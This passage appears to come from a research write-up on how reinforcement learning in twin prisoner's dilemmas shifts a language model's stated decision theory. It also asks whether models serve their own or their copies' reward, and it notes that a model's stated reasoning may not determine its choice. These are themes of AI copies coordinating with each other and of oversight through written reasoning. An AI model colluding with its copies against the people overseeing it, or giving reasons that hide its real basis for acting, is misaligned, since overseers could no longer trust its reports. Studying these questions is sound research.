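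Redwood Research also remarks that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal decision theory. This is true of the learners above that credit each choice only with the chooser's payoff, but not in general, since REINFORCE learns to cooperate with a copy or to one-box under other credit rules.

### What language models answer

The Kimi study reports that, when asked which decision theory they preferred, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a function that all its copies compute, so it should one-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with its copies.

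After Kimi learned to defect, it named causal decision theory as correct 3.4 times as often as before, in 1,000 samples. Kimi also answered 130 questions from DTBench, a 2024 benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues that scores whether an answer agrees with causal theory, evidential theory, both or neither. It switched from a purely evidential answer to a purely causal one on 24 questions and the other way on two, a net shift of about 32 per cent of the questions it had first answered in purely evidential terms.

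Training on concrete games can therefore change how a model answers questions about abstract ones. But we still can't infer from a model's answers how it was trained. Models are trained on a lot of writing about Newcomb's problem, and developers may also train them to discuss philosophy in a certain way. Before the experiment, Kimi's answers already favoured functional decision theory and similar views over causal and evidential decision theory. The experimenters think it very unlikely that companies train their released models in environments that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma.

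The answers also depend heavily on wording. After training, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, compared with none before. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 trials either before or after training. In its written reasoning, it comes to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

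Even a consistent answer about decision theory would not show whose reward a model pursues, because a decision theory specifies only how to pursue a goal. A model that endorses causal decision theory will cooperate with its copy if it wants the sum of both payoffs, while one that endorses functional decision theory will cooperate even if it wants only its own payoff. In one example from early in Kimi's training, two copies run rival market stalls and choose whether to hold their prices or cut them. Kimi reasoned that the other copy would do whatever it did, so holding would earn it 1 point and cutting would earn it 0. This sounds like an agent that wants its own reward and treats its copy as choosing with it, but a model's stated reasons may not determine its choice.

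A literature search found no experiment that directly tests whose reward a trained model serves. The market stall scenario could test this if the prompt had one more sentence, saying that the other stall has already held its price and did so without predicting the reply. A model that maximizes only its own reward would then cut its price, earning 2 points instead of 1. A model that maximizes the two stalls' combined reward would hold its price, for a total of 2 points instead of 1.
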